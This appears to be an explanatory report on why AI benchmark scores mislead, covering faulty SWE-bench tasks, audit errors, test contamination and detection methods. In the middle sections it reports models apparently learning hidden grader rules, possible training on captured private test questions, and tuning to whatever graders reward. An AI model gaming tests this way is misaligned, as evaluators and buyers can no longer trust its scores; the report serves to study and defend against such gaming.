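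The site covers roughly 102,000 results on 635 benchmarks. Of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length. Every result from a test of agents lacked the limits on the run. Reuel and colleagues also compared 180 cases in which both the developer and an outsider had reported a score for the same model and benchmark. On average, the outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers reported none.

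Some of these gaps may come from the collection method. The site relies on converted files and scraped leaderboards, so it could miss a setting that a developer mentions late in a long PDF. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers also share many details with bodies such as national AI safety institutes that they don't share with the public. But a buyer with only the public record could repeat almost none of these tests exactly. Independent scores are also rare, since 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a result from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the site's 5% threshold in just over half of cases.

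Ganhotra (2026) proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail" in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. He wants every score to come with the results of a manual task review, the hidden requirements in the tests, the steps taken against leaks and the remaining uncertainty. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, he thinks the developer should publish a second score for those alone. He would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks.

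| Proposal | Scope | Most useful addition | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Results that would rule a danger in or out | Does not judge the quality of the test |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks of models and agents | Objectives come before the choice of benchmark | Voluntary, and apparently still a draft |
| Evaluation Cards | Published results on 635 benchmarks | Shows gaps and conflicting scores across sources | Depends on what people publish |
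| Ganhotra's audit trail | Coding benchmarks, including internal ones | A second score on the cleaner tasks | One writer's proposal, with nobody to enforce it |

STREAM is probably the best starting point for a decision about weapons risk, because it requires developers to connect the score to a conclusion. Ganhotra's second score would be more useful to a company choosing a coding assistant than more detail about settings.

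### A filled-in record

In August 2024, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-4o had solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. The announcement and its footnotes provide much of the information needed for a record of what was measured.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | GPT-4o solves 33.2% of the tasks, or 166 of 500 |
| Model version | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 |
| Test version and split | SWE-bench Verified, all 500 tasks, as released on 13 August 2024 |
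| Harness | Agentless, an open-source harness, with default or closest documented settings |
| Tools | Access to the project's code but not to the tests |
| Attempts per task | One run with a single random seed; tries within the run not stated |
| Compute | Not stated |
| Exclusions | Reviewers removed unsuitable tasks before the test; none stated for the run |
| Scoring rule | A task counts as solved only if the new tests and the existing ones all pass |
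| Uncertainty | Not stated; about 29% to 37% by the usual formula |
| Contamination checks | None reported; OpenAI considered contamination likely |
| Who ran it | OpenAI, which made the model and helped make the benchmark |

This is a fairly good record by the standards of the field, and OpenAI also released its reviewers' notes on individual tasks. The version of the test matters too. GPT-4o had scored only 16% on the original SWE-bench with the same harness, so most of the difference came from the choice of tasks.

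Details left blank cause trouble later, when someone finds a fault and wants to know how much it matters. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) audits cybersecurity benchmarks for 15 kinds of fault, covering 120 combinations of benchmark and fault. It records whether a fault was present separately from the fault's effect on scores. Measuring that effect required changing one thing and scoring the model again, which may be impossible if nobody can reconstruct the original configuration.

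### Auditing the tasks

A complete record can still describe a bad test. The two best-known audits of individual tasks concern SWE-bench Verified and its successor, SWE-bench Pro.

Each SWE-bench task comes from a real bug report or change request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads the report and the code and writes a fix, and it succeeds if the fix passes a set of hidden tests. The project's programmers wrote those tests to check their own fix and did not expect anyone to use them as an exam. One test in the original benchmark required the program to print a warning with exact wording, although the report did not mention a warning. The programmers had settled the wording in a discussion that the model could not see.

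OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove SWE-bench tasks with vague instructions or unfair tests. It hired 93 Python developers to examine 1,699 tasks from the benchmark. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 for each flaw, and OpenAI discarded the task if any of them gave a 2 or a 3 or noted another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI picked the final 500 from the rest.

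That filter was strict, but it still let many bad tasks through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a new review of 138 of the 500 tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team confirmed every problem they raised. They found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

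In 35.5% of the audited tasks, about 49, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct fix did not need. For example, one task asked for a program to read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8%, about 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked for things the task had not asked for. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the programmers' fix had dealt with three faults and the tests covered all of them. Another 5.1%, about seven tasks, had other problems.

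The reviewers in 2024 were probably at a disadvantage because they had to imagine which correct solutions a test might reject. By 2026, OpenAI had stronger models and could look for faults in the tasks those models repeatedly failed. But choosing tasks this way tends to miss tests that are too lenient, because models usually pass them every time, even with incomplete work. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, so the number of faulty tasks could be well above 82, and the undiscovered faults may well be ones that push scores up.

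OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because its tests of what models remembered had also shown that answers had leaked, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It then audited the 731 public tasks in Pro, where the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents built on OpenAI's Codex system ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers examined each task.

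The agents' review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the total), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). The two agreed on the kind of fault in 74% of the tasks that the agents' review had flagged. They disagreed most about lenient tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents' review in 4.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% is between the two overall rates. The company withdrew its recommendation in July, five months after making it.

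OpenAI had an interest in both audits because it sells coding models, had helped make one benchmark and had promoted the other. The best score on Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and a company with new models to sell has a reason to prefer a test with more room for improvement. But the findings embarrassed OpenAI, because its own models had seen some of the answers and its advice had been wrong. The detailed examples from Verified are also convincing, because any programmer can compare the instructions with the test and see the mismatch.

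The totals are harder to check because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task in either of the 2026 audits, though it had published such notes in 2024. Without those verdicts, nobody can recalculate an old score using only the sound tasks. An outside team could still audit the public tasks from scratch if it had the money to pay several engineers per task. It could not do the same for a private benchmark, such as the "Expert-SWE (Internal)" test on which OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5.

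### How high an honest score can go

Suppose a model solves every fair task and fails every task whose test rejects correct work. Its score is a rough ceiling for honest performance. On Verified, 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty, so the ceiling is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The top score in February was already near that ceiling, at 80.9%.

For Pro, the calculation has to leave out the tests that are too lenient, since a model can pass those without finishing the work.

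| | Agents' review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Public tasks | 731 | 731 |
| Judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Broken mainly because the test is too lenient | 30 | 69 |
| Broken in other ways | 170 | 180 |
| Tasks an honest model could pass | 561 | 551 |
| Ceiling | 76.7% | 75.4% |
| Best reported score | 80.3% (about 587 tasks) | 80.3% (about 587 tasks) |

The best reported score is therefore 26 to 36 tasks above the ceiling. This is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the model cheated, because a model can pass a broken task without cheating. For example, it might choose the name `get_annotation` because the surrounding code uses similar names. The reviewers may also have called some fair tasks broken. Sorting the faults into lenient and strict is approximate too, since the engineers often found more than one fault in a task.

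The engineers counted 551 fair tasks and 180 broken ones. A model that solved every fair task would need to pass only 36 of the broken ones, or 20%, to reach 80.3%. Lucky guesses and good knowledge of programming habits might account for that. A model that solved 95% of the fair tasks, which is still remarkable, would need to pass about 64 broken ones, or 35%. The fewer fair tasks the model solved, the more it would need some other source of help, such as a memory of the published fix or a copy of it found during the run.

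A score below the ceiling can still be misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks on Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and on at least one of them it used knowledge of a later release of the software. A model could solve dozens of tasks this way, fail as many fair ones, and end up with an ordinary total.

The ceiling also matters for safety rules. Suppose a company treats a score of 80% on Pro as the sign of a dangerous level of skill. A model that solved every fair task and failed the rest would score about 75%. The company would attribute the shortfall to the model's lack of skill, when the unfair tasks caused it.

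### Secret tests have faults too

Keeping tasks secret also means fewer people can notice mistakes in them. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 43 problems in the hardest tier. Outsiders could hardly have found those errors because they could not see most of the problems. Scores from before and after the correction come from different tests, even where a chart shows them on the same line, so the record has to state which version was used.

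DualChem, a benchmark Scale AI developed with CAISSI, raises the same difficulty. Its 600 questions, which Scale keeps private, cover chemistry that can be used for good or harm. FedScoop reports that the best models answer about 67% correctly. Experts wrote the questions and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them, which is reassuring, but a reader still cannot tell how many of the wrong answers come from gaps in the models' knowledge and how many from faulty questions.

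ISED suggests that the owners of a sensitive test publish how they made and validated it, along with a general description of its contents and, perhaps, some invented sample questions. They can show the real questions to a few trusted organisations. If the test is used to decide whether a model is dangerous, at least one of those organisations should both run the test and review its answer key. Otherwise, any mistakes in the questions will give an outside evaluator the same wrong score as the developer.

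### Does the test measure the ability it names?

A test can support the wrong conclusion even if all its tasks are fair. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. ISED distinguishes this from external validity, the extent to which the test reflects the conditions in which people will use the model.

Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team so that the model can take over its bug triage. Triage means deciding which reports are real, which are urgent and who should deal with them. SWE-bench tests none of this, because each task gives the model a genuine fault to repair. Fewer than 10% of the tasks in Verified would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. Even with perfect tests, a score of 70% would support only the claim that the model can often make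 short repairs to a dozen well-known Python projects.

Faulty tasks can also damage construct validity. If a model passes because it guessed or remembered an unstated function name, the task has measured guessing or memory. A few such tasks among 500 hardly matter, but 82 of them can decide which of two leading models ranks first.

*Measuring what matters* (2025), an Oxford-led paper by Bean, Kearns and colleagues, is devoted to construct validity, and Reuel and colleagues drew on it when they decided what an evaluation report should contain. Checkers can also borrow methods from psychology. For a coding benchmark, they can test whether scores correlate with results on other coding tests, and whether they also correlate with a skill the benchmark isn't meant to measure, such as following instructions. The most useful comparison is with real results, for example whether a model with a higher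 score produces more repairs that a project's programmers accept. That comparison takes time and access to people's work, and a developer about to launch a model may have neither.

### When the audit itself is wrong

A quicker method is to edit the questions and see whether the score changes. Rewording a question should leave the score about the same, but an edit that changes the right answer should change the score. Companies and auditors can automate these checks and include the results in evidence for regulators.

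Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, tried this on five safety benchmarks with two small, freely available models, using 200 questions from each benchmark. They averaged the size of the score change for each kind of edit and then calculated a ratio:

ratio = change after edits to meaning ÷ the largest of (change after edits to format, change after rewording, 0.01)

A ratio well above 1 suggests the model responds more to meaning than to presentation. The 0.01 prevents division by zero. It also means that an error that removes the two surface changes will make the ratio very large.

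This happened with ToxiGen, a benchmark for recognising toxic statements. The scoring program looked for the words "toxic" and "non-toxic" among the model's 50 most likely next words. Usually neither was there, so the program recorded the more common answer. Edits to format and wording then had no effect on the score, since the recorded answer was always the same. Edits to meaning changed the correct answer, so the score moved by 0.2. The formula then gives a ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.01, or 20, which looks like excellent evidence for the benchmark although the model's judgement played no part in it. Li and colleagues had introduced this bug while fixing another, and found it only by inspecting the raw probabilities.

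They ran into several other errors that a reader could not have seen in the final numbers:

- On two benchmarks, one kind of format edit never reached the program that scored the model. An earlier check had missed this because it looked at a different file.
- On another test, the software could read only 44% of a model's answers and marked the rest wrong. Any edit that changed the style of the answers also changed how many the software could read.
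- One model scored 0.99 on a test of stereotypes, which looked like near-perfect fairness. The software had counted the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so the score really meant that the model almost always preferred the stereotype.
- When they calculated the uncertainty for one older result, the software treated the original questions and their edited versions as unrelated, which made the margin of error unreliable.

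One result remained ambiguous even with correct software. On BBQ, a social bias benchmark, swapping one demographic group for another did not change a model's score. This could mean the model is fair, or that the test is too hard for it. The model scored 34% on questions with three options, about the same as the 33% expected from guessing.

Li and colleagues set six conditions for confirming an audit result. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark met them all, but none could have, because the researchers had not yet fully put two of the conditions into practice. Their work is a single preprint about two small models, and it covers only audits that edit questions. It does not estimate how often professional auditors make such mistakes, but it does show that competent people can produce several plausible but false results in one project.

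One proposal is for auditors to publish a log of every error they find in their own work. For each error, they would say how they found it, which results it affected, what the wrong number was, how they fixed it and how much the fix changed the result. A log of the checks they ran would also help readers tell whether an auditor who reports no errors was careful or didn't look.

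## How test answers reach a model in training

Even a fair test gives a wrong score if the model has already learned the answers. Developers train a model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing, mostly from the web. The result is called a base model. In post-training, the developer uses chosen examples and reinforcement learning to teach it to follow instructions and finish tasks. Test answers can enter the training material at either stage, often unintentionally.

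### Copies on the web

The simplest route starts when somebody posts a benchmark's questions online. The questions can then enter training data without anyone recognizing them as a test. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a set of French and English models, traces one example. An educational website had published much of the electrical engineering part of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, with answers and explanations. The site's content ended up in DCLM, a large collection of web text that the Allen Institute for AI used to train its OLMo-2 model.

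Outsiders can search an open training collection for the text of test questions and count the matches, but only a developer's own staff can search training data it keeps secret. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) describes two admitted cases. A filter bug let several benchmarks into GPT-3's training data, and OpenAI later found that it had accidentally trained on parts of the BIG-bench benchmark. The *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) compiled 566 submissions from 23 contributors who had looked for test items in training collections and models.

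A model's output can also show that it saw a test in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) described an experiment with four public base models. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote the next questions in the test, in order and with their answers, although none of them was in the input. In one programming problem, it reproduced the original's misspelling "examble".

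Baidu's ERNIE reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and 80.1% of the school maths test GSM8K. Base models from DeepSeek and Tencent reproduced only 9.1% and 6.7% of HumanEval, so training on the web doesn't inevitably lead to copying on ERNIE's scale. These percentages probably understate the problem, because they count a question only if the model also writes out the official answer exactly. For example, ERNIE's figure is only 6.1% on HumanEval+, which uses the same problems as HumanEval but has its own reference solutions. The results don't prove that Baidu trained on the tests intentionally, since it may have collected a copy of the test files without noticing.

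### Published fixes and source documents

Some answers were public before the test existed. For a SWE-bench task, the programmers' fix, their discussion and the release notes for the next version are usually online. A model trained on this material may reproduce the fix from memory, much as GPT-5.2 used information it had learned about a later software release.

Test answers can reach a model even when the test is secret. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes a private genetics test built from published case reports. Nobody has leaked the questions, but a model trained on the reports can recall which gene goes with which disease instead of working it out. Testing whether a model can predict a discovery from older evidence has a similar weakness if the model's training data include the discovery.

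Test answers can enter training data without anyone intending it, and they are easy to overlook because they appear in ordinary documents. Outsiders can find these documents, but only the developer knows which ones it used in training. Whether the score is contaminated depends on what it is supposed to show. Recalling a case report is a fair way to answer if the score is meant to show knowledge of the medical literature, but misleading if it is meant to show that the model can diagnose a case nobody has described before.

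### Reworded questions in Soofi S

Developers often expand their training text by using AI to rewrite it. If the text includes test questions, the rewritten versions contain the answers in different words.

On 13 July 2026, a German consortium of research institutes and companies released Soofi S, an open model for German and English, with a detailed inventory of its training data. According to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), people outside the team then examined one of the published datasets, QA-base, and found reworded questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. These included questions from GPQA's much-cited Diamond subset, in English and in machine-translated German.

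The team had meant to fill QA-base with reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks. Benchmark makers usually label practice questions "train" and keep them separate from the test questions. GPQA has no practice questions, and Hugging Face, the site that hosts it, puts the whole test under the default label "train". The team's software relied on that label, so it added GPQA test questions to QA-base. The same mistake brought in items from three other tests, which the team did not use to evaluate the model.

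During the training phase that included QA-base, the model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, or from 64 to 86 of the 198 questions. The leak may explain only part of this. The same phase added a lot of mathematics, science and code, and the model gained 18.3 points on HumanEval and 9.0 on the science and engineering part of MMLU. QA-base made up about 0.05% of the data. The team would have to repeat the phase without the leaked questions to find out how much they contributed.

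When Soofi S launched, The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reported that it led Nemotron, an Nvidia model with the same design, by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond, and attributed the lead to the consortium's choice of German data. The result no longer supports that claim.

The team had watched the score throughout training and noticed nothing wrong, because it rose gradually and no faster than some other scores. By 24 July the consortium had removed GPQA from its results, recalculated the averages for all 16 models it compared, reported that the ranking was unchanged, and released a corrected dataset. Nicolas Flores-Herr of Fraunhofer IAIS, one of the institutes involved, cited the incident as evidence that openness works, since outsiders could find the problem only because the data were public. Outsiders did find it that way, but the team had the same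 data all along and could have checked. The Decoder adds that a separate evaluation on withheld questions confirmed the model's results, but Ellamind, the company that ran it, belongs to the consortium.

### Practice material that resembles the test

Apart from the mistake, QA-base was fairly ordinary. Droste and colleagues compare it to benchmark-based data that other developers used for Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3. A developer can go further by writing thousands of new questions in the style of a test, or by tuning the model to give whatever answers the grader seems to reward. This is usually called benchmaxxing. It is deliberate but not necessarily done in bad faith, because the same exercises can teach a real skill.

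Training material that contains test answers looks like ordinary training data and stays in the developer's files, so outsiders see only that the model does worse when the test changes. MaxxBench, for example, alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from a coding benchmark called DeepSWE. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may also be somewhat harder, so familiarity with the originals may not explain the whole drop.

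Soofi S shows a milder pattern. It scored slightly higher than Nemotron on HumanEval (73.8% against 72.2%) but lower on LBPP (31.0% against 38.1%), a coding test that Droste and colleagues call contamination-aware.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's output also seems to include rules that its tasks don't state. Terminal-Bench grades agents with tests hidden from them while they work. One task asks for four-part harmony in the style of Bach and specifies no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. These ranges might come from a harmony textbook, but other evidence is harder to explain that way. While solving tasks normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro produced apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. In an earlier study, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict a hidden rule,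 and the model kept following the rule.

An AI judge counted the 9 tasks, so the count may include mistakes. Nobody has shown how the model learned the rules. It might have read the test files, or a developer could have used the benchmark's tasks for reinforcement learning. With reinforcement learning, attempts that happened to follow a hidden rule would have earned a reward, and the model could have learned the rule without seeing it written down.

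### Private questions and the MiniMax allegation

Even when a test is kept private, the company that runs the model can see its questions. Evaluators usually test a new model through an API, a connection that carries each question to the company's server and brings back the answer. The company can store these questions, and ordinary logging may do so without any intent to cheat. Picking out the test questions and training on them, however, would be deliberate.

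M3.1 Flash, a new model from the Chinese company MiniMax, did surprisingly well on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. Only 600 of the test's roughly 6,000 questions are public. According to the Italian site TecnoAndroid, someone known online as Binkg suggested on 19 October 2026 that MiniMax had captured the rest in June, when Artificial Analysis tested the previous model, M3, and had then trained M3.1 Flash on them. Artificial Analysis published its M3 results between 1 June, when the model became available through MiniMax's API, and 12 June, when the public could first download it.

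Binkg then changed one of the published questions slightly so that it had a different correct answer. According to TecnoAndroid, every other model in the trial answered the new version correctly, while M3.1 Flash gave the answer to the original question.

This is a reason for suspicion but weak evidence for the theory. The trial used only one altered question, and it came from the public 600, which M3.1 Flash could have learned from the web, so the trial does not show that the model had seen any of the private questions. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M3* (2026) lists three other companies that offered M3 in June and does not state whose servers received the test. The questions would also have arrived without answers, so MiniMax would have had to work out thousands of them itself. It could have done so with a stronger model and a search engine, but that would have taken much more work than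 copying a file.

An innocent explanation for at least some of the improvement is that the newer model attempted more questions. M3 attempted only 30.9% of the questions and got 15.0% of the total right, about half of those it tried. A model that declines fewer questions will probably get more right, though the test also penalises wrong guesses. The full headline of *Le nouveau modèle IA M3.1 Flash de la société chinoise MiniMax* (2026) mentions a high rate of hallucination, which would fit a model that guesses more.

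TecnoAndroid treats the theory as unconfirmed, and its article includes no reply from MiniMax or Artificial Analysis. M3.1 Flash's overall rank probably does not depend on this one test, because AA-Omniscience is one of nine tests in Artificial Analysis' main index. M3.1 Flash scores 29 points on that index, against 19 for M3, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax* page.

Artificial Analysis can check where it sent its questions, but only MiniMax can check what it stored and used for training. Artificial Analysis could also write new questions fairly easily, since an AI agent generates them from academic and industry sources, according to its *AA-Omniscience* page. The allegation matters beyond MiniMax because evaluators have been relying more on keeping tests secret. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had added private tests to its index and given them more weight to prevent gaming.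 If Binkg is right, a private test may stay private only until it is first run on a developer's own servers.

### What planted questions add to a score

Researchers can measure the effect of a leak most cleanly by training two copies of a model on the same data, adding test questions to one copy's data, and comparing the scores. Angulo and colleagues recount a 2023 experiment in which Yang and colleagues trained a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters, on reworded test questions. Its scores reached the level of GPT-4's, then one of the strongest models in the world.

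Newer work suggests that the gain from contamination varies. According to Angulo and colleagues, a 2025 study by Kocyigit and colleagues found that the gain depends on scale, and a 2026 study by Spiesberger and colleagues found that training data can raise a score just by having a similar structure to the test. So nobody can correct a contaminated score, such as Soofi's on GPQA, by subtracting a standard amount.

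The effect of leaked questions on a score depends on the share of questions that leaked (f), the model's score on those questions with the leak (r), and the score it would have had on them without the leak (p).

inflation = f × (r − p)

If 30% of a test's questions leaked, and a model gets 95% of them right instead of the 60% it would have got without the leak, its total score is 10.5 points too high. Outsiders rarely know what the model would have scored without the leak. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* avoids needing that figure by marking every leaked question wrong, which in this example would remove 28.5 points. By that method, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85.2 to 68.6, and it drops from first to last of the four models compared.

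That is a worst case, and the paper's figures suggest the real effect could be much smaller. ERNIE reproduced 85.4% of the questions on the science test OpenBookQA. The other 14.6% contributed 14.2 points to its score, so it answered about 97% of them correctly, compared with about 99% of the leaked ones. If those remaining questions were new to the model and no easier than the rest, the leak added only a point or so. But ERNIE may have seen them too and failed to recite them word for word. The same calculation for GSM8K gives about 87% on the remaining questions and 92% on the leaked ones. These figures don't show which explanation is right, but an experiment that deliberately plants test questions in the training data could.

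### Why filters and canary strings fail

The usual filter cuts each test question into short runs of words and removes any training document that contains one of them. This catches exact copies but can miss reworded questions. For example, a test might ask, "A train leaves Leipzig at 9:00 and travels at 120 km/h. When does it reach Berlin, 180 km away?" A training document might contain, "Berlin is 180 km from Leipzig. If a train sets off at nine and covers 120 km each hour, what time does it arrive?" The answer to both is 10:30, but they share no more than two words in a row. A filter strict enough to remove the second version would also remove a vast amount of harmless text. A developer can have an AI model compare meanings instead, but this takes more computation and may remove ordinary textbook exercises.

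Soofi's team now searches its training data for runs of words that also appear in its tests. The search would probably have missed the reworded GPQA questions. The team also now checks every dataset against a list of approved training material, which addresses the actual cause.

Developers who want to keep a test out of their training data can also search the data for the test's canary string, a piece of marker text, and drop any file that contains it. This works only if developers cooperate and the string stays with the questions when people copy them. BIG-bench had a canary string, but parts of the benchmark still got into OpenAI's training data.

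| Route | Filter for shared wording | Canary string |
|---|---|---|
| Copies on the web | Works if the developer has the test and the filter has no bugs | Fails if someone copies the questions without the string |
| Published fixes and source documents | Fails: the documents do not contain the test questions | Fails: the documents never had the string |
| Reworded or translated questions | Usually fails: few runs of words match | Fails: the rewriting software leaves the string out |
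| Practice material that resembles the test | Fails: the questions are new | Fails: the questions never had the string |
| Questions sent to a developer's servers | Fails: the developer has no official copy to compare, and a dishonest one would not filter | Fails unless the evaluator sends the string with every question |

An evaluator could attach the string to every question, but a dishonest company could then use it to identify exactly which traffic to save. The model might also be able to tell from the string that it was taking a test.

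Keeping test questions private also creates a problem for honest developers, because they cannot filter questions they have never seen from their training data. If a private question appears on a website, a developer may train on it by accident. Under Angulo and colleagues' classification, a private test set prevents only the direct leak of its questions, not leaks through source documents, later discoveries or familiar patterns.

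### The cost of disclosure

Soofi's team had to withdraw some of its launch results because it had let people see its data. A company that had the same software fault but kept its data secret would still be advertising the higher score, and might not know the score was wrong.

Suppose two models would each score 60 on a test, but leaked answers raise both scores to 65. One developer finds the leak, reports it and publishes 60 with an explanation. The other doesn't check for leaks and publishes 65. A buyer who compares the two numbers will choose the second model, and may also remember the first developer as the one with the contamination problem.

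Known cases are a poor guide to which companies have the worst contamination, because outsiders can't test every model equally well. They could make ERNIE recite test questions because Baidu had released its base model, but they can't run the same experiment when a company offers only a finished model through an API. Secrecy also hurts innocent companies. If MiniMax never touched the private questions, it would have to let an outsider examine its logs and training data to prove it.

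Angulo and colleagues propose attaching a short disclosure form to each score, with "unknown" allowed as an answer. When a model's training data is secret, that is often the only truthful answer an outsider can give. They also had two outside readers examine 41 documents, about half of them evaluation papers and the rest from AI developers and other organisations. None of the documents covered every kind of contamination on their list, which includes answers that a model finds during the test. The two readers often disagreed about how to classify the documents, so the study's finer percentages should be treated with caution. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recommends that developers routinely publish reports on how they removed test material. But honest developers who do so will remain at a disadvantage as long as buyers treat a missing report as a clean one.

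## Testing a score for contamination

How well someone can test a score for contamination depends mainly on what they have access to. A developer can search its own training data for the benchmark's questions. An outsider who has the model's token probabilities, the chances it assigns to each possible next word fragment, can look for signs that the benchmark was in the training data. Most buyers and journalists have only the model's answers. Tests that rely on answers alone are the easiest to run, but their results are the hardest to interpret.

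### Searching the training data

The most direct method is to search the training data for runs of words that also appear in the test, as developers' filters do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a match is suspicious if shared runs of eight words cover more than 80% of the test question.

A 40-word question contains 33 runs of eight words. If coverage is the share of those runs that appear in a document, a document with 27 of them crosses the threshold. But changing every eighth word, five in all, breaks every run and reduces coverage to zero. Shorter runs or a lower threshold would catch more edited copies, but would also flag stock phrases such as "Which of the following statements best describes the", which appear in thousands of exams.

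An exact match can also occur when a model hasn't seen the test questions. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of SQuAD, a reading test whose passages come from Wikipedia. Almost any model trained on web data has seen the passages, but it may not have seen the questions. A contamination percentage therefore means little without the matching rule used to calculate it. For example, *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites a report on Meta's Llama 2 that found significant contamination in over 16% of MMLU. A stricter or looser rule could have given a very different number.

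*Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) points out that searching for shared words also misses translations. Semantic matching is meant to catch these by comparing meanings. A model converts each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages that have similar meanings. A program then flags pairs whose similarity is above a chosen threshold. Many of the flagged pairs are ordinary exercises, so someone has to read them and decide which ones give away the answer.

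### Signs of familiarity in token probabilities

Membership inference estimates from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest version measures how predictable the text is to the model, but "The capital of France is Paris" is predictable even to a model that never read that exact sentence. Min-K% therefore uses only the text's least likely tokens, because unseen text usually contains a few that the model gives very low probability. Another method adjusts for repetition in the text by measuring how much ordinary file compression shrinks it.

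*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on 11 open models with known training data. It reports each method's AUC, the chance that the method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen dataset the model has seen than to a randomly chosen one it hasn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. The AUC was 0.585 for plain predictability, 0.599 for Min-K% and 0.759 for the compression method.

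Dataset inference combines weak signals from many questions. An auditor measures how familiar the model seems with the suspect questions, does the same for a comparison set the model cannot have seen, and tests whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. The two sets must be alike in every other way. If the comparison questions are longer or more technical, they may be less predictable to the model for that reason alone, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that the model trained on the suspect set.

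Finding a suitable comparison set is hard. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three leading methods on 25 models and got the right answer in 201 of 335 cases (60%). One experiment used samples of 2,000 documents, about the size of a benchmark, from an open training collection called the Pile. Half of the samples came from the part the models had trained on and half from the part held back.

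| Method | How it works | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | Compares the suspect set with a real unseen set | 28 of 32 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Generates its own comparison text | 12 of 32 |
| CoDeC | Checks whether examples from the same dataset make a text more predictable | 16 of 32 |

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference cleared every sample of Hacker News posts that the models had trained on and flagged every sample that they hadn't. CoDeC flagged everything. Only the method with a real comparison set did well, but an auditor of a popular benchmark will rarely have a set of similar questions that has stayed private. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of the training data are still the most reliable basis for claiming that a test is uncontaminated.

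### The order test

Oren and colleagues found a way to test for contamination without a comparison set. Suppose a benchmark's makers shuffle 1,000 questions and publish them in the shuffled order. A model that was not trained on the file may still assign some orders a higher probability than others, such as those that put similar questions together. But the makers chose the published order at random, so it is no more likely than any other to be one of these. If the model assigns it a higher probability than almost every other order, the model probably learned the order from a copy of the file.

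An auditor shuffles the questions m times, asks the model for the probability of each version, and calculates a p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the model had never seen the test:

p = (1 + number of shuffles the model finds more likely than the published order) ÷ (m + 1)

The 1 in the numerator counts the published order, which is one of the m + 1 orders compared. If the model assigns a higher probability to three of 99 shuffles than to the published order, p is 4 ÷ 100, or 0.04. If it does so for none of them, p is 0.01, the lowest possible value with 99 shuffles. A p of one in a million would require almost a million shuffles of the whole test.

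A second version of the test needs far less computing. The auditor divides the file into, say, 50 blocks of consecutive questions and shuffles only within each block. For each block:

difference = log probability of the published order − average log probability of the shuffled orders

If the file was not in the model's training data, these differences should average about zero. A t-test then shows whether the average is higher than chance would explain. This version can detect a slight but consistent advantage for the published order, even if many individual shuffles score higher.

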